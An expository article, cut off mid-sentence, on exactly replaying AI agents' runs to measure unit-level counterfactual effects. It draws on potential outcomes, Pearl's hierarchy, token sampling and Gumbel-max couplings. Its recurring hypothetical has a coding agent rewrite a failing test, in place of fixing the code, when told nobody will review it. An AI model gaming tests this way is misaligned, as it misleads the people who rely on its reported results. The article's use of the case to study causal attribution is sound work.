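# Exact replay of AI agents and unit-level counterfactuals

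## Units, counterfactuals and how a language model produces an action

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in steps. At each step, a language model writes text, and ordinary software executes any commands in that text. Because the agent is a program, a researcher can in principle save its state partway through a task, let it continue, and later restore the saved state and rerun the agent from there. Exact replay means a rerun from a restored state in which every output is identical to the original if nobody changes anything.

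Exact replay is of interest mainly because one can change something and see whether the agent acts differently. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a failing test pass, its instructions include the sentence "nobody will review this change", and it rewrites the test instead of repairing the code. Would the same agent, at that same moment, have rewritten the test without that sentence? Nobody could answer this question about a human programmer, because the moment can't be repeated. With a program, it seems, one can restore the saved state, delete the sentence and run the agent again. The argument that this works draws on the statistics of cause and effect and on the mechanics of text generation, and it needs fairly exact terms from both.

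### One unit, two potential outcomes

Building on work by Donald Rubin, Holland (1986) set out the statistical vocabulary compactly in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. A unit, written u, is the thing a treatment acts on, such as a patient, a plot of land or a piece of laboratory equipment. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *Causality*, also tie the unit to a point in time, so one person on two days is two units. For AI agents, a natural first choice of unit is one agent at one moment of one run.

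For Holland, the effect of a treatment t is always relative to an alternative, the control c, and the unit must have been able to receive either one. By this test, a pupil's schooling can be a cause of an exam result, but the pupil's race or gender cannot.

Each unit then has two potential outcomes. Y_t(u) is the outcome that would follow if u received t, and Y_c(u) is the outcome that would follow if u received c. The causal effect of t on u, relative to c, is the difference

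Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

For the coding agent, let t be the instructions with the sentence about review and c the instructions without it, and let Y be 1 if the agent rewrites the test and 0 if it does not. The effect of the sentence, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), is 1 if the sentence caused the rewrite, −1 if it prevented it, and 0 if the agent would have done the same thing either way. In the actual run, the instructions included the sentence and the agent rewrote the test, so Y_t(u) = 1. The effect is therefore 1 or 0, but we cannot tell which from that run's outcome. The missing value, Y_c(u), is a unit-level counterfactual, which is the potential outcome of a particular unit under a condition it did not meet.

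Nobody can observe both Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of t on u. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then takes a test. The student can't spend the same year on both. In another, someone flicks a light switch, sees the lamp come on, and feels sure of knowing both values. Holland accepts this confidence but attributes it to assumptions, chiefly that the lamp responds the same way at different times and that one trial doesn't affect the next. Someone who had seen the lamp flicker by itself all evening would lose that confidence. An agent under replay is much closer to the lamp than to the fourth-grader, which is encouraging, but the result will still rest on similar assumptions.

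### What an average can and cannot tell

Experimenters usually get round the problem by changing the question. Let T be the average of Y_t(u) − Y_c(u) over a whole population of units. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so

T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c),

where E stands for the average over the population. The two terms on the right no longer have to come from the same units. Some units can receive t and supply the first average, while others receive c and supply the second.

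The data give the average of Y_t among the units that received t, which may differ from the average of Y_t over all units. If doctors give a drug only to patients who would do badly on it, the average outcome in the treated group will be worse than the average if the whole population took the drug. Random assignment solves this problem because a coin toss is unrelated to either potential outcome. The treated group's average then matches, up to chance, the average that the whole population would have shown under treatment. The same holds for the control group, so the difference between the two observed averages estimates T.

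The average effect T is the right quantity for some purposes, such as Holland's example of a state education director choosing one reading programme for every first-grader. But if effects vary a good deal from unit to unit and we are interested in one particular unit, he warns, "T may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it!" We can apply T to an individual unit only by assuming that the effect is the same for every unit. Researchers can partly test that assumption by splitting the population into groups and estimating T in each. Different results would refute it, but equal results would only make it plausible, because each is an average over units whose effects may still differ.

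### Seeing, doing, imagining

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers, which he called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what can be learned from observation alone, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the other two with a car. "If I brake hard, will the car avoid an accident?" is a question about doing. "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" belongs to imagining, because the driver did brake and the question concerns what would have happened otherwise. The usual notation is P(y | x) for seeing, P(y | do(x)) for doing, and P(y_x | x′, y′) for imagining, which is the probability that Y would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

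A structural causal model supplies answers at all three layers. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts:

- background variables, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, and which one can think of as noise;
- the variables of interest;
- a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its direct causes and from its share of the noise;
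- a probability distribution over the background variables.

All the randomness in the model comes from the noise. Fixing the noise determines every other variable, so Bareinboim and colleagues can use u for a setting of the noise and also call it a unit. Each value of u represents one patient, including everything about that patient that the model omits. An intervention replaces the function for the treatment variable with a constant and leaves the other functions and u unchanged. The resulting value of Y is the potential outcome for that unit, the same quantity as Holland's Y_t(u).

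In these terms, seeing means running every u through the original functions and adding up the probabilities. Doing means repeating this after the replacement, which gives the interventional distribution, or how often each outcome occurs across many runs when an experimenter imposes a condition. Imagining means running the same u through both the original and the modified functions and pairing the two results.

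Answers at different layers can differ sharply. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a drug helps patients with a hidden natural resistance to a disease and harms those without it. Physicians mostly prescribe it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. In the observed data, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. Yet 25% would survive if everybody were treated, and 40% if nobody were. At the third layer, the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died. They could calculate that last figure because they had written the model themselves. No experiment could have measured it, since, as they put it, "these patients cannot be resuscitated and submitted to the alternative condition".

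A smaller example of theirs shows why experiments do not settle such questions in general. For each patient, one coin determines whether the patient gets a treatment, and a second coin, together with a rule, determines whether the patient lives. Under rule A the second coin alone decides, while under rule B the treatment swaps which side of that coin means the patient lives.

| Second coin | Rule A, untreated | Rule A, treated | Rule B, untreated | Rule B, treated |
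|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies | dies | lives | dies |
| 1 | lives | lives | dies | lives |

Under either rule, half the treated patients live and half the untreated patients live, so the average effect is zero and no randomised trial, however large, can distinguish the rules. Suppose one patient received the treatment and died. The second coin must have shown 0. The probability that this patient would have survived without treatment is therefore 0 under rule A and 1 under rule B, even though both rules produce identical experimental data.

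Experiments often narrow the range more than this. Suppose that, over a very large number of runs, the coding agent rewrites the test in 30% of runs with the sentence about review and in 10% of runs without it. At one extreme, the agent would still rewrite the test with the sentence in every run where it would do so without it, so the sentence accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points. At the other extreme, there are no runs where the agent would rewrite the test both with and without the sentence. The sentence then accounts for all 30 points and also prevents rewriting in the 10% of runs where the agent would otherwise have done it. So if the agent rewrites the test in a run with the sentence, the chance that it would not have done so without the sentence is between two-thirds and one. More runs would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but would not narrow this interval.

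Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that this gap exists for almost every structural causal model, meaning that another model agrees with it on every possible experiment but disagrees on some counterfactual. (Here "almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.) The statistician Philip Dawid has questioned whether counterfactual statements are meaningful at all, but his doubt would carry less weight if someone could actually run the missing condition.

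We can determine counterfactuals in two cases, and both are relevant to computer programs. First, if no noise enters an outcome, so that the treatment alone fixes it, experiments reveal the counterfactuals. Second, someone who has the functions themselves doesn't need to infer them from data. Pearl writes in *3 layer causal hierarchy* that randomised trials can estimate quantities in the second layer, while the third requires the structural equations or at least some of their properties. Bareinboim and colleagues mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where the mechanisms may be understood well enough to simulate. A language model may also qualify, since its mechanism is stored in a file.

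### From text to token to action

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set by training. The model uses its weights and the text it is given to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. If it picks "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. This process doesn't change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a new prompt changes only the context and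 the network's temporary activity. The weights fix a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action for each input.

Temperature controls how evenly the probabilities spread. A lecture on *Large Language Models* at the University of Washington has the formula. With s(w) for the score of token w and τ for the temperature,

P(w) = exp(s(w)/τ) / Σ exp(s(v)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Low temperatures exaggerate the differences between scores and high ones flatten them. If the figures from Jurafsky and Martin hold at τ = 1, the same scores give:

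| Token | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

As τ approaches zero, the probability of "all" approaches one. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, gives the same result without any randomness. It would put the agent in the noise-free case, where experiments suffice. In practice, people often prefer some randomness. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point to evidence that models perform worse when forced to be deterministic. Users also can't always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a user sets.

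Any randomness enters when the next token is picked. One simple method divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities, so that "all" occupies 0 to 0.44, "the" 0.44 to 0.77, and so on. The computer then produces a random number, and if the number is 0.61, the next token is "the". These random numbers, called the sampling noise, normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Anyone who records the generator's state at a given token can therefore reproduce the noise from that token onward.

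Chatzi and colleagues express this as a structural causal model. One function, determined by the architecture and weights, maps the text so far to a probability distribution. A second maps that distribution and a noise value to a token. They illustrate the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual with a model that has said its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue with fresh noise is an intervention, and the answer may then turn to thanking the user for asking. A counterfactual shows how this particular answer would have continued, which requires reusing the original noise as well. In their illustration, the sentence then continues with the colour of lavender. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) draws the same distinction and also uses "counterfactual" only for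 text that shares its sampling noise with the original.

An agent adds a loop around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, facts such as the current working directory, and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run the command `ls`, which lists files. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before a final message ends the turn. Codex sends the conversation history with each request, so the server does not have to remember earlier ones. When the history grows too long, the program replaces it with a condensed version. Tool calls can also create and edit files on the user's machine,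 and those changes remain in place for later calls.

An agent's action is thus the product of fixed weights, a text, some random numbers and a computing environment, and a researcher with full access can store all of them. The claim that exact replay escapes Holland's problem rests on this. Let u be the coding agent just before it touched the test. The original run, with the sentence about review in place, gave Y_t(u) = 1. The researcher restores the text, the files and the state of the random generator from that moment, removes the sentence, and runs the agent again. If the restoration is exact, and if the restored agent counts as the same unit, the second run gives Y_c(u). The researcher then has both potential outcomes for a single unit and can subtract Y_c(u) from Y_t(u) to get the unit-level effect.

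## How an exact rerun makes both outcomes observable

Subtracting Y_c(u) from Y_t(u) gives the effect of the treatment only if the two runs differ only in the treatment. This is easy to picture for a language model alone, which takes in text and a random number and outputs a token. An agent also runs commands and reads the results, some of which may be random too, so we need to write the whole loop as functions.

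### The agent loop as a chain of functions

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) did this for small game-playing agents at DeepMind in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. They describe each time step t with four quantities: the state of the world w_t, the agent's observation o_t, its memory m_t, and its action a_t. Each quantity is usually treated as random. For example, the action follows a probability distribution P(a_t | m_t) that depends on the memory. They move all the randomness into a single element ω, the random seed, and replace the four distributions with four functions.

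| Quantity | Function | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| World state | w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω) | files and processes after the last command |
| Observation | o_t = O(w_t, ω) | the output of that command |
| Memory | m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω) | the conversation history with the output added |
| Action | a_t = A(m_t, ω) | the next message or tool call |

The right-hand column shows how the scheme fits the coding agent. One of the agent's actions may consist of hundreds of tokens, each with its own random number, so it helps to think of ω as the full list of random numbers that the run will use. The function M usually just appends text, but it also uses random numbers when a model summarizes a long history.

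Drawing ω at random and applying the functions gives the original probabilities. Other sets of functions would give the same probabilities, as Déletang and colleagues mention in a footnote.

The starting state and ω fully determine a run, so a simulator can rewind it to any step and replay it from there. Changing ω at the start produces a new run, while keeping ω and changing the state at step 2 produces a branch that shares its first step with the original.

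For the coding agent just before it touched the test, u comprises the files and processes, the conversation history, and the random numbers still to come. Chaining the four functions from that moment to the end of the run gives one long function F, and the potential outcome under condition c is

Y_c(u) = F(u, c).

Both potential outcomes are values of the same function F at the same u. Nobody could work out F by reading the weights, but running the program is enough to evaluate it.

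### Record, restore, check, alter

In practice the procedure has five steps.

1. While the agent works, save the history, the files and processes, the exact model version and the position of every random generator at the chosen moment. Log everything the agent does afterwards.
2. Restore the saved state and let the agent continue with nothing altered. Compare this unedited replay with the log.
3. If every output matches, restore the saved state again and change one condition, such as the sentence about review.
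4. Let the agent continue with the same random numbers. This is the altered replay.
5. Compare its outcome with the outcome of the original run.

If the agent leaves the test alone in the altered replay, the reason may be the missing sentence or a file that we forgot to restore. Step 2 rules out the forgotten file if the unedited replay reproduces the log, at least for the commands that the original run issued. The altered agent may issue other commands that depend on something nobody saved, so a successful check is good evidence of a faithful restoration, but not proof.

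Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call for such a check behind any claim about what a particular run would have done. They separate three properties that people often call replay. The first is that the environment and running processes are restored to their earlier state, the second is that continuations with the same random inputs are bit-for-bit identical, and the third is that continuations with independent random inputs have the same distribution. A claim about one run needs the second property. Several research groups already rerun agents from intermediate points, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run.

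The effect we measure depends on which moment we restore. In our example, the sentence about review was in the instructions from the start. By the time the agent reaches the test, it may already have written "since nobody will check, a quick fix will do" in its notes. If we restore that moment and delete the sentence, the notes remain, so the comparison gives only the effect of seeing the sentence from that point on, given everything that has already happened. To measure the sentence's whole effect, we must restore a moment before the agent first read it, which here is the start of the run.

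Existing methods carry out parts of the procedure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a protocol for diagnosing failed agents in a deterministic environment. The software restores a state by executing every recorded action again, and it checks that each observation matches the recording byte for byte before changing anything. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. For comparison, it also runs five continuations from the agent's original action. All the continuations use fresh random numbers, so the protocol measures a difference in success rates from a given state but does not show what the recorded run would have done had the action been different.

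*Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from the ten that a search agent sees at one step. The replay reuses the logged steps up to that point, and the paper attributes any later change in the agent's behavior to the missing document "and to nothing else". That attribution is correct if the agent is deterministic from there on or reuses its random numbers. If it samples afresh, some of its later steps would have differed even with the document present.

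The system in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) alters or redraws one step, runs the agent forward many times and compares the distributions of outcomes. Reusing the same random numbers in both branches would better isolate the effect of the change, but Shah considers this hard once the two texts diverge and leaves it for later. He does report that a local model with a fixed seed, serving one request stream, replays exactly. The unedited replay of step 2 is therefore achievable for the model itself, at least in that favourable setting.

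### Recorded noise in place of inferred noise

Counterfactual reasoning normally has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise from what happened, action imposes the other condition, and prediction computes the new outcome from the inferred noise. The counterfactual probability from Pearl's third layer is then

P(y_x | x′, y′) = Σ 1[Y_x(u) = y] · P(u | x′, y′),

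where the sum runs over all values of u, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The last factor, P(u | x′, y′), is the product of abduction. It is usually spread over many values, because many settings of the noise would have led to the same observed facts.

The model continued "So long and thanks for" with "the", so a reader who has only the text and the probabilities can infer that the random number lay between 0.44 and 0.77. If a change to the prompt had raised the probability of "all" to 0.60 and lowered that of "the" to 0.25, the same random number would have produced "all" if it was below 0.60 and "the" if it was between 0.60 and 0.85. The reader can therefore estimate a 48% chance of "all" and a 52% chance of "the". A researcher with a log can look up the number, find that it was 0.61, and know that the model would still have picked "the".

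An agent's run contains thousands of such choices, each dependent on the ones before it, so inferring the noise can leave a very wide range of possible continuations. With a log, P(u | x′, y′) assigns all probability to one value of u, and the sum has a single term. The medical equivalent would be a complete record of everything about the patient that could affect the outcome, and a way to repeat the case from the start.

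### The once-only assumption

Neither is available for patients, but experimenters can still sample some counterfactual distributions, even for units that nobody can reset, as Raghavan and Bareinboim showed in *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025). They call a counterfactual distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through some sequence of physical actions, measuring all the variables in question on the same unit. Many writers have concluded from the lack of both that counterfactuals lie beyond experiment altogether. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023), for example, calls it "impossible in principle to empirically verify a counterfactual claim".

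The experimenter can pick a unit at random, observe a variable, or set a variable at random. In some settings, the experimenter can also change a variable only in the input to one later mechanism. Suppose auditors suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalises red cars. They can recolour a blue car in the video, so that the ticketing model receives footage of a red car although the driver and everyone else on the road reacted to a blue one. An ordinary randomised trial cannot provide this outcome, because it mixes two conditions.

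The limits in their paper come from the assumption that a unit can undergo a given causal mechanism at most once. There seems to be no way to return a patient to the moment before they took a drug. Even if an antidote reverses the drug's effect, the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a second trial would amount to a trial on a new unit with a different u.

From this assumption, Raghavan and Bareinboim derive a complete test of which distributions are realizable. Even with the finest possible control over which mechanism perceives what, an experimenter can sample from a distribution only if the distribution never requires the same variable under two different conditions. In their example, a college screens applications with two models, one for admission and one for financial aid. The college can send both models the same CV under names that suggest different races, and so observe admission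 under one name together with aid under the other. When they simulated 1,000 classifiers trained to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary experiments, nearly half still discriminated noticeably. Classifiers trained directly on the counterfactual measure nearly always met the requirement.

Under the once-only assumption, the college cannot observe the admission decision for one applicant under both names, because the admission model would have to run twice. More generally, the joint distribution P(Y_x, Y_x′) is never realizable when X affects Y. Holland's Fundamental Problem, which others take as a starting point, thus follows from this assumption.

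But the admission model is a program, so if the college has kept the CV and the state of any random generator, it can run the model under one name, restore it, and run it under the other. No tolerance builds up, and u has not changed. This does not contradict the theorem, which depends on a condition that a restorable program does not meet.

In the ticketing example, the auditors can run the model on a red and a blue version of the same video, but they can't have the driver repeat the same journey in a car of another colour. So the once-only rule presumably still applies to any mechanism the experimenter cannot restore. There may be no such mechanism for an agent confined to a saved computing environment, but if the agent emailed a colleague and acted on the reply, the experimenter cannot restore the colleague.

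Realizability assumes that one mechanism cannot run on one unit under conflicting inputs. The claim that resetting lifts this restriction is so far only a short inference from the definitions, and none of the recent work on realizability seems to make it. A follow-up paper, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026), proves that counterfactuals outside the realizable set also cannot be calculated exactly from realizable data, unless one adds assumptions about the form of the functions. One such counterfactual is P(y_x | x′, y′), the quantity that abduction is meant to supply. In the paper's simplest case, with one treatment, one outcome and possible hidden common causes, observational data leave this probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Randomised trials can narrow the range and counterfactual data can narrow it further, but in general they do not determine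 the exact value. The main text does not discuss systems that an experimenter can reset. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies realizability to the choice of actions and keeps the same restriction. On the engineering side, Shah treats an agent's run as a structural causal model but does not discuss realizability.

If we accept the inference, we can add restoring the unit to its state before the mechanism ran, including the noise, to the list of physical actions. Joint statements about one run then become observable. For example, "The agent rewrote the test with the sentence in place and would not have done so without it" means that Y_t(u) = 1 and Y_c(u) = 0. The original run gives the first value, and the altered replay gives the second.

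The same pairs also show each run's type. In an example from Raghavan and Bareinboim's follow-up, participants in a drug-rehabilitation programme fall into four types. Some recover only with counselling, some only without it, some either way and some in neither case. Nobody knows any participant's type or how common each type is. Runs of the coding agent fall into four corresponding types, and one altered replay shows a run's type. Doing this for a random sample of recorded runs gives an estimate of how common each type is.

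### Two programs that averages cannot separate

The benefit of an exact rerun is clearest when averages cannot distinguish two programs. Let u be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each program receives either instruction A or instruction B and may take a shortcut. Program 1 takes it when u is below 0.5, under both instructions. Program 2 takes it when u is below 0.5 under A, and when u is at least 0.5 under B.

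| Random number | Program 1, A | Program 1, B | Program 2, A | Program 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u below 0.5 | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut | no shortcut |
| u at least 0.5 | no shortcut | no shortcut | no shortcut | shortcut |

Both programs take the shortcut in half of their runs under each instruction. As with the two drug rules, the average effect is zero, and we cannot tell the programs apart with any number of ordinary trials. Here, however, we can replay the same run with the other instruction and observe both outcomes.

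Suppose both programs took the shortcut under instruction A with u = 0.3. We restore them, switch the instruction to B and keep u at 0.3. Program 1 takes the shortcut again, but Program 2 does not. With u = 0.8, neither program takes the shortcut under A, and only Program 2 takes it under B. Writing Y = 1 for a shortcut, the effect Y_A(u) − Y_B(u) is 0 in every run of Program 1. For Program 2 it is 1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, so the instruction changes the outcome of every run.

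If we know that a program is one of these two, we can tell which from a single pair of runs. We don't know this about a real agent, and the instruction may change some runs but not others, so we need a sample. Suppose each of 60 randomly chosen runs has the same outcome under both instructions. If the instruction changed 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no change in 60 would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. The instruction is therefore unlikely to change much more than 5% of runs.

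All of this depends on keeping u. If we restore the programs but draw a new random number for the run under B, each program takes the shortcut with probability one half, whatever it did under A. The two outcomes then agree in half of the pairs for each program, and we learn no more than we would from an ordinary experiment. A restored state with fresh noise gives samples from an interventional distribution, which is what *ReplayRCA* and Shah estimate. That may be all an engineer needs to find the step worth fixing. The fresh noise also explains why *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that continuing from a frozen state with one factor changed "does not by itself prove causal identification", and that a study must still state its controls, repeats and possible confounders. In that paper, replay has to reconstruct the recorded state, but the model need not produce the same tokens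 again.

A difficulty with the example is that the two programs have the same policy, since each takes the shortcut with probability one half under either instruction. They differ only in how they turn a random number into an action. In a language model, that step depends on the sampler's design, so two engineers could load the same weights and end up with different programs.

### What the argument needs

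For a real agent, replay yields both potential outcomes of one unit only under several conditions.

- The noise must carry over. The altered run needs the same random numbers at corresponding choices, even when its text becomes longer or shorter than the original. We also need some reason to care about the particular rule that turns those numbers into tokens.
- The arithmetic must repeat. The same weights and the same text must give the same probabilities each time, closely enough that no choice of token changes.
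- The record must identify what ran. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) reports on three real safety-evaluation records, none of which fully pinned down the model behind the run. For such a record, the paper concludes, a counterfactual replay is not even well defined.
- The restoration must be complete. It has to include files, processes, memory and the positions of all random generators, and the first run must leave nothing behind that could affect the second.
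- The alteration must change only the chosen condition, at a moment that fits the question.
- The restored agent must be the same unit as the original. If it is only a very good copy, the two runs form a closely matched experiment on two units, and Y_c(u) for the original remains unobserved.

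## What it means to hold the sampling noise fixed

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and separate software called the sampler turns those numbers into tokens. Two samplers can give every token the same probability and still pick different tokens from the same random number. The result of rerunning an agent with the same seed is therefore well defined only if we know which sampler is running and which random number goes with which choice. The sampler and this assignment of random numbers make up the coupling, the rule by which the same random numbers produce outcomes under two different conditions.

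### Two samplers, three answers

Suppose a model samples one of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. In the actual run their probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model sampled *a*. In the altered run the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Which token would the model have sampled?

One sampler is the method from the first section, which cuts the line from 0 to 1 into segments. It is usually called inverse-CDF sampling, after the cumulative distribution function (CDF), the running total of the probabilities. It has three steps.

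1. List the tokens in a fixed order, such as their order in the model's vocabulary.
2. Add up the probabilities along the list. For the order a, b, c, the running totals in the actual run are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.
3. Draw one random number u between 0 and 1, and take the first token whose running total exceeds u.

Since the original run produced token a, u must have been below 0.5. In the altered run the running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so u gives token a again if it is below 0.2, which has a 40% chance, and token b otherwise, which has a 60% chance. Token c is impossible, although its probability rose more than any other. If the vocabulary had listed the tokens in the order a, c, b, the altered totals would be 0.2, 0.7 and 1. Token a would still have a 40% chance, but token c would have the other 60% and token b would be impossible.

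Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for every token.

1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. For each token, draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and compute the noise value g = −log(−log r). Such values follow what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution.
3. Add each token's noise to its log probability. The token with the highest total wins.

With noise of this shape, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Here is one set of noise values that makes a win the actual run:

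| Token | Noise | Log probability, actual | Total, actual | Log probability, altered | Total, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | −0.69 | 0.31 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| b | 0.2 | −1.20 | −1.00 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| c | 0.6 | −1.61 | −1.01 | −0.69 | −0.09 |

With these values, c wins the altered run. Other noise values would also have made a win the actual run, and some of them lead to a or b in the altered one. To find out how often, write E for −log r. The token with the highest total is then the one with the smallest value of E divided by its probability. For a to win the actual run and b the altered one, E_a must lie between 2/3 and 5/3 of E_b, and E_c must exceed 5/3 of E_b. Each E follows an exponential distribution, so the probability of this is

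1/(1 + 2/3 + 5/3) − 1/(1 + 5/3 + 5/3) = 3/10 − 3/13 ≈ 0.069.

Dividing by 0.5, the probability that a wins the actual run, gives 13.8% for b. A similar calculation gives 40% for a, which leaves 46.2% for c.

| Sampler | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-CDF, order a, b, c | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Inverse-CDF, order a, c, b | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max | 40% | 13.8% | 46.2% |

All three samplers produce the tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the actual run and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the altered one. Their interventional distributions are all the same, so they cannot be distinguished by any number of runs with fresh noise. The 40% for a also depends on the order in which the sampler adds up the probabilities. A sampler that sorted the tokens by probability first would put c first in the altered run, and every u below 0.5 would give c.

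These percentages describe what someone can infer from the token alone. If u was logged as 0.35, each sampler gives a single answer, but the answers still differ. The sampler with the order a, b, c gives b, and the one with the order a, c, b gives c.

### Counterfactual stability

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) considers whether some couplings are better than others, using an application in medicine. Oberst and Sontag wanted to find the patients for whom a treatment policy learned by a computer would have led to a different outcome.

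In one example, a patient can move to one of four states. The probabilities of states 1 to 4 are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual treatment, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The patient moved to state 2. Inverse-CDF sampling in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 implies that the alternative would have led to state 3, even though the alternative makes state 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of state 2. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same method implies state 4.

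To exclude the first kind of answer, Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and let p be the probabilities in the actual run and p′ those in the altered one. Another outcome j may replace i only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i,

that is, only if the alteration multiplied the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. For state 3 the factor is 0.83 and for state 2 it is 1, so the patient cannot switch from 2 to 3. Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies the condition. The noise is the same in both runs, so the gap between two outcomes' totals changes only through their probabilities, and an outcome that was ahead stays ahead unless the other gains on it. In the medical example, Gumbel-max leaves the patient in state 2 with probability 77% and moves the patient to state 4 otherwise.

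The condition has some intuitive appeal. With only two outcomes, it means that a change that makes an outcome more likely never prevents it. It rules out the sorting sampler, under which a run that produced c would have produced a instead, even though the probability of c rose from 0.2 to 0.5. It also rules out Program 2 from the earlier example, which reversed its behaviour when the instruction changed, although the probabilities stayed the same.

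The stability condition does little to narrow the choice of coupling, though. In the example with a, b and c, the factors are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, and all three couplings in the table satisfy the condition. It doesn't keep changes to a minimum either. The patient's state 2 was equally likely under both treatments, so there is a stable coupling that never moves the patient. Chatzi and colleagues add that common settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens can break the guarantee. They also cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's argument that the condition needs a justification from the subject matter and sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

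A further difficulty for agents is that stability at each token does not guarantee stability in the outcome of a run. If the coding agent's whole run were a single choice between rewriting the test and leaving it alone, stability would settle the question left open by the rates of 30% and 10%. The sentence about review would be responsible for exactly two-thirds of the rewrites, the lowest share consistent with those rates. But a run contains thousands of choices, and a single changed token may lead the agent to a different file and change everything it does afterward.

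*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* gives another argument for Gumbel-max. In a model of human choice that Louis Thurstone published in 1927, each option has a fixed score, independent noise from one distribution is added to every score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If there are more than two options and the choices follow the standard formula for token probabilities, the noise must be Gumbel noise. The paper presents this as an appeal to precedent, which seems right. One can find out whether a server adds noise to scores at all by reading its code.

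### Recorded noise and inferred noise

Chatzi and colleagues built Gumbel-max into the sampler. At each step, they stored the state of the random generator (16 integers in PyTorch) instead of a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. They recomputed the noise from that state when they needed it.

They had two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Ministral, answer 2,000 questions from real chat logs. In each answer they replaced one token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. The model then rewrote everything after the replacement, either with the recorded noise or with fresh noise. With Gumbel-max sampling, reusing the recorded noise kept the new text closer to the original in edit distance than fresh noise did, for both models. Inverse-CDF sampling had the same effect on Llama, but a smaller one. So the apparent importance of a one-token change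 depends partly on the sampler.

Even with the noise fixed, small changes to the text can have large effects. In one example, a story has Captain Lyra reach a golden island and lose her crew, her family and herself. Renaming her Maeve and reusing the noise produced a story that at first ran exactly as before, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The new name had slightly changed the probabilities of later tokens, and at some point the change was enough that a different token was selected.

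The method can also show effects on individuals that don't appear in group figures. Llama generated census data for 114 fictional people, and the median income was the same for men and women. When Chatzi and colleagues changed each person's sex and kept the sampling noise fixed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. This result also depends on the sampler, because another coupling could assign the changes to different people.

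Often nobody has recorded the noise, and an investigator has to infer it. For Gumbel-max, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* does this with a procedure called hindsight Gumbel sampling. For each token in the text:

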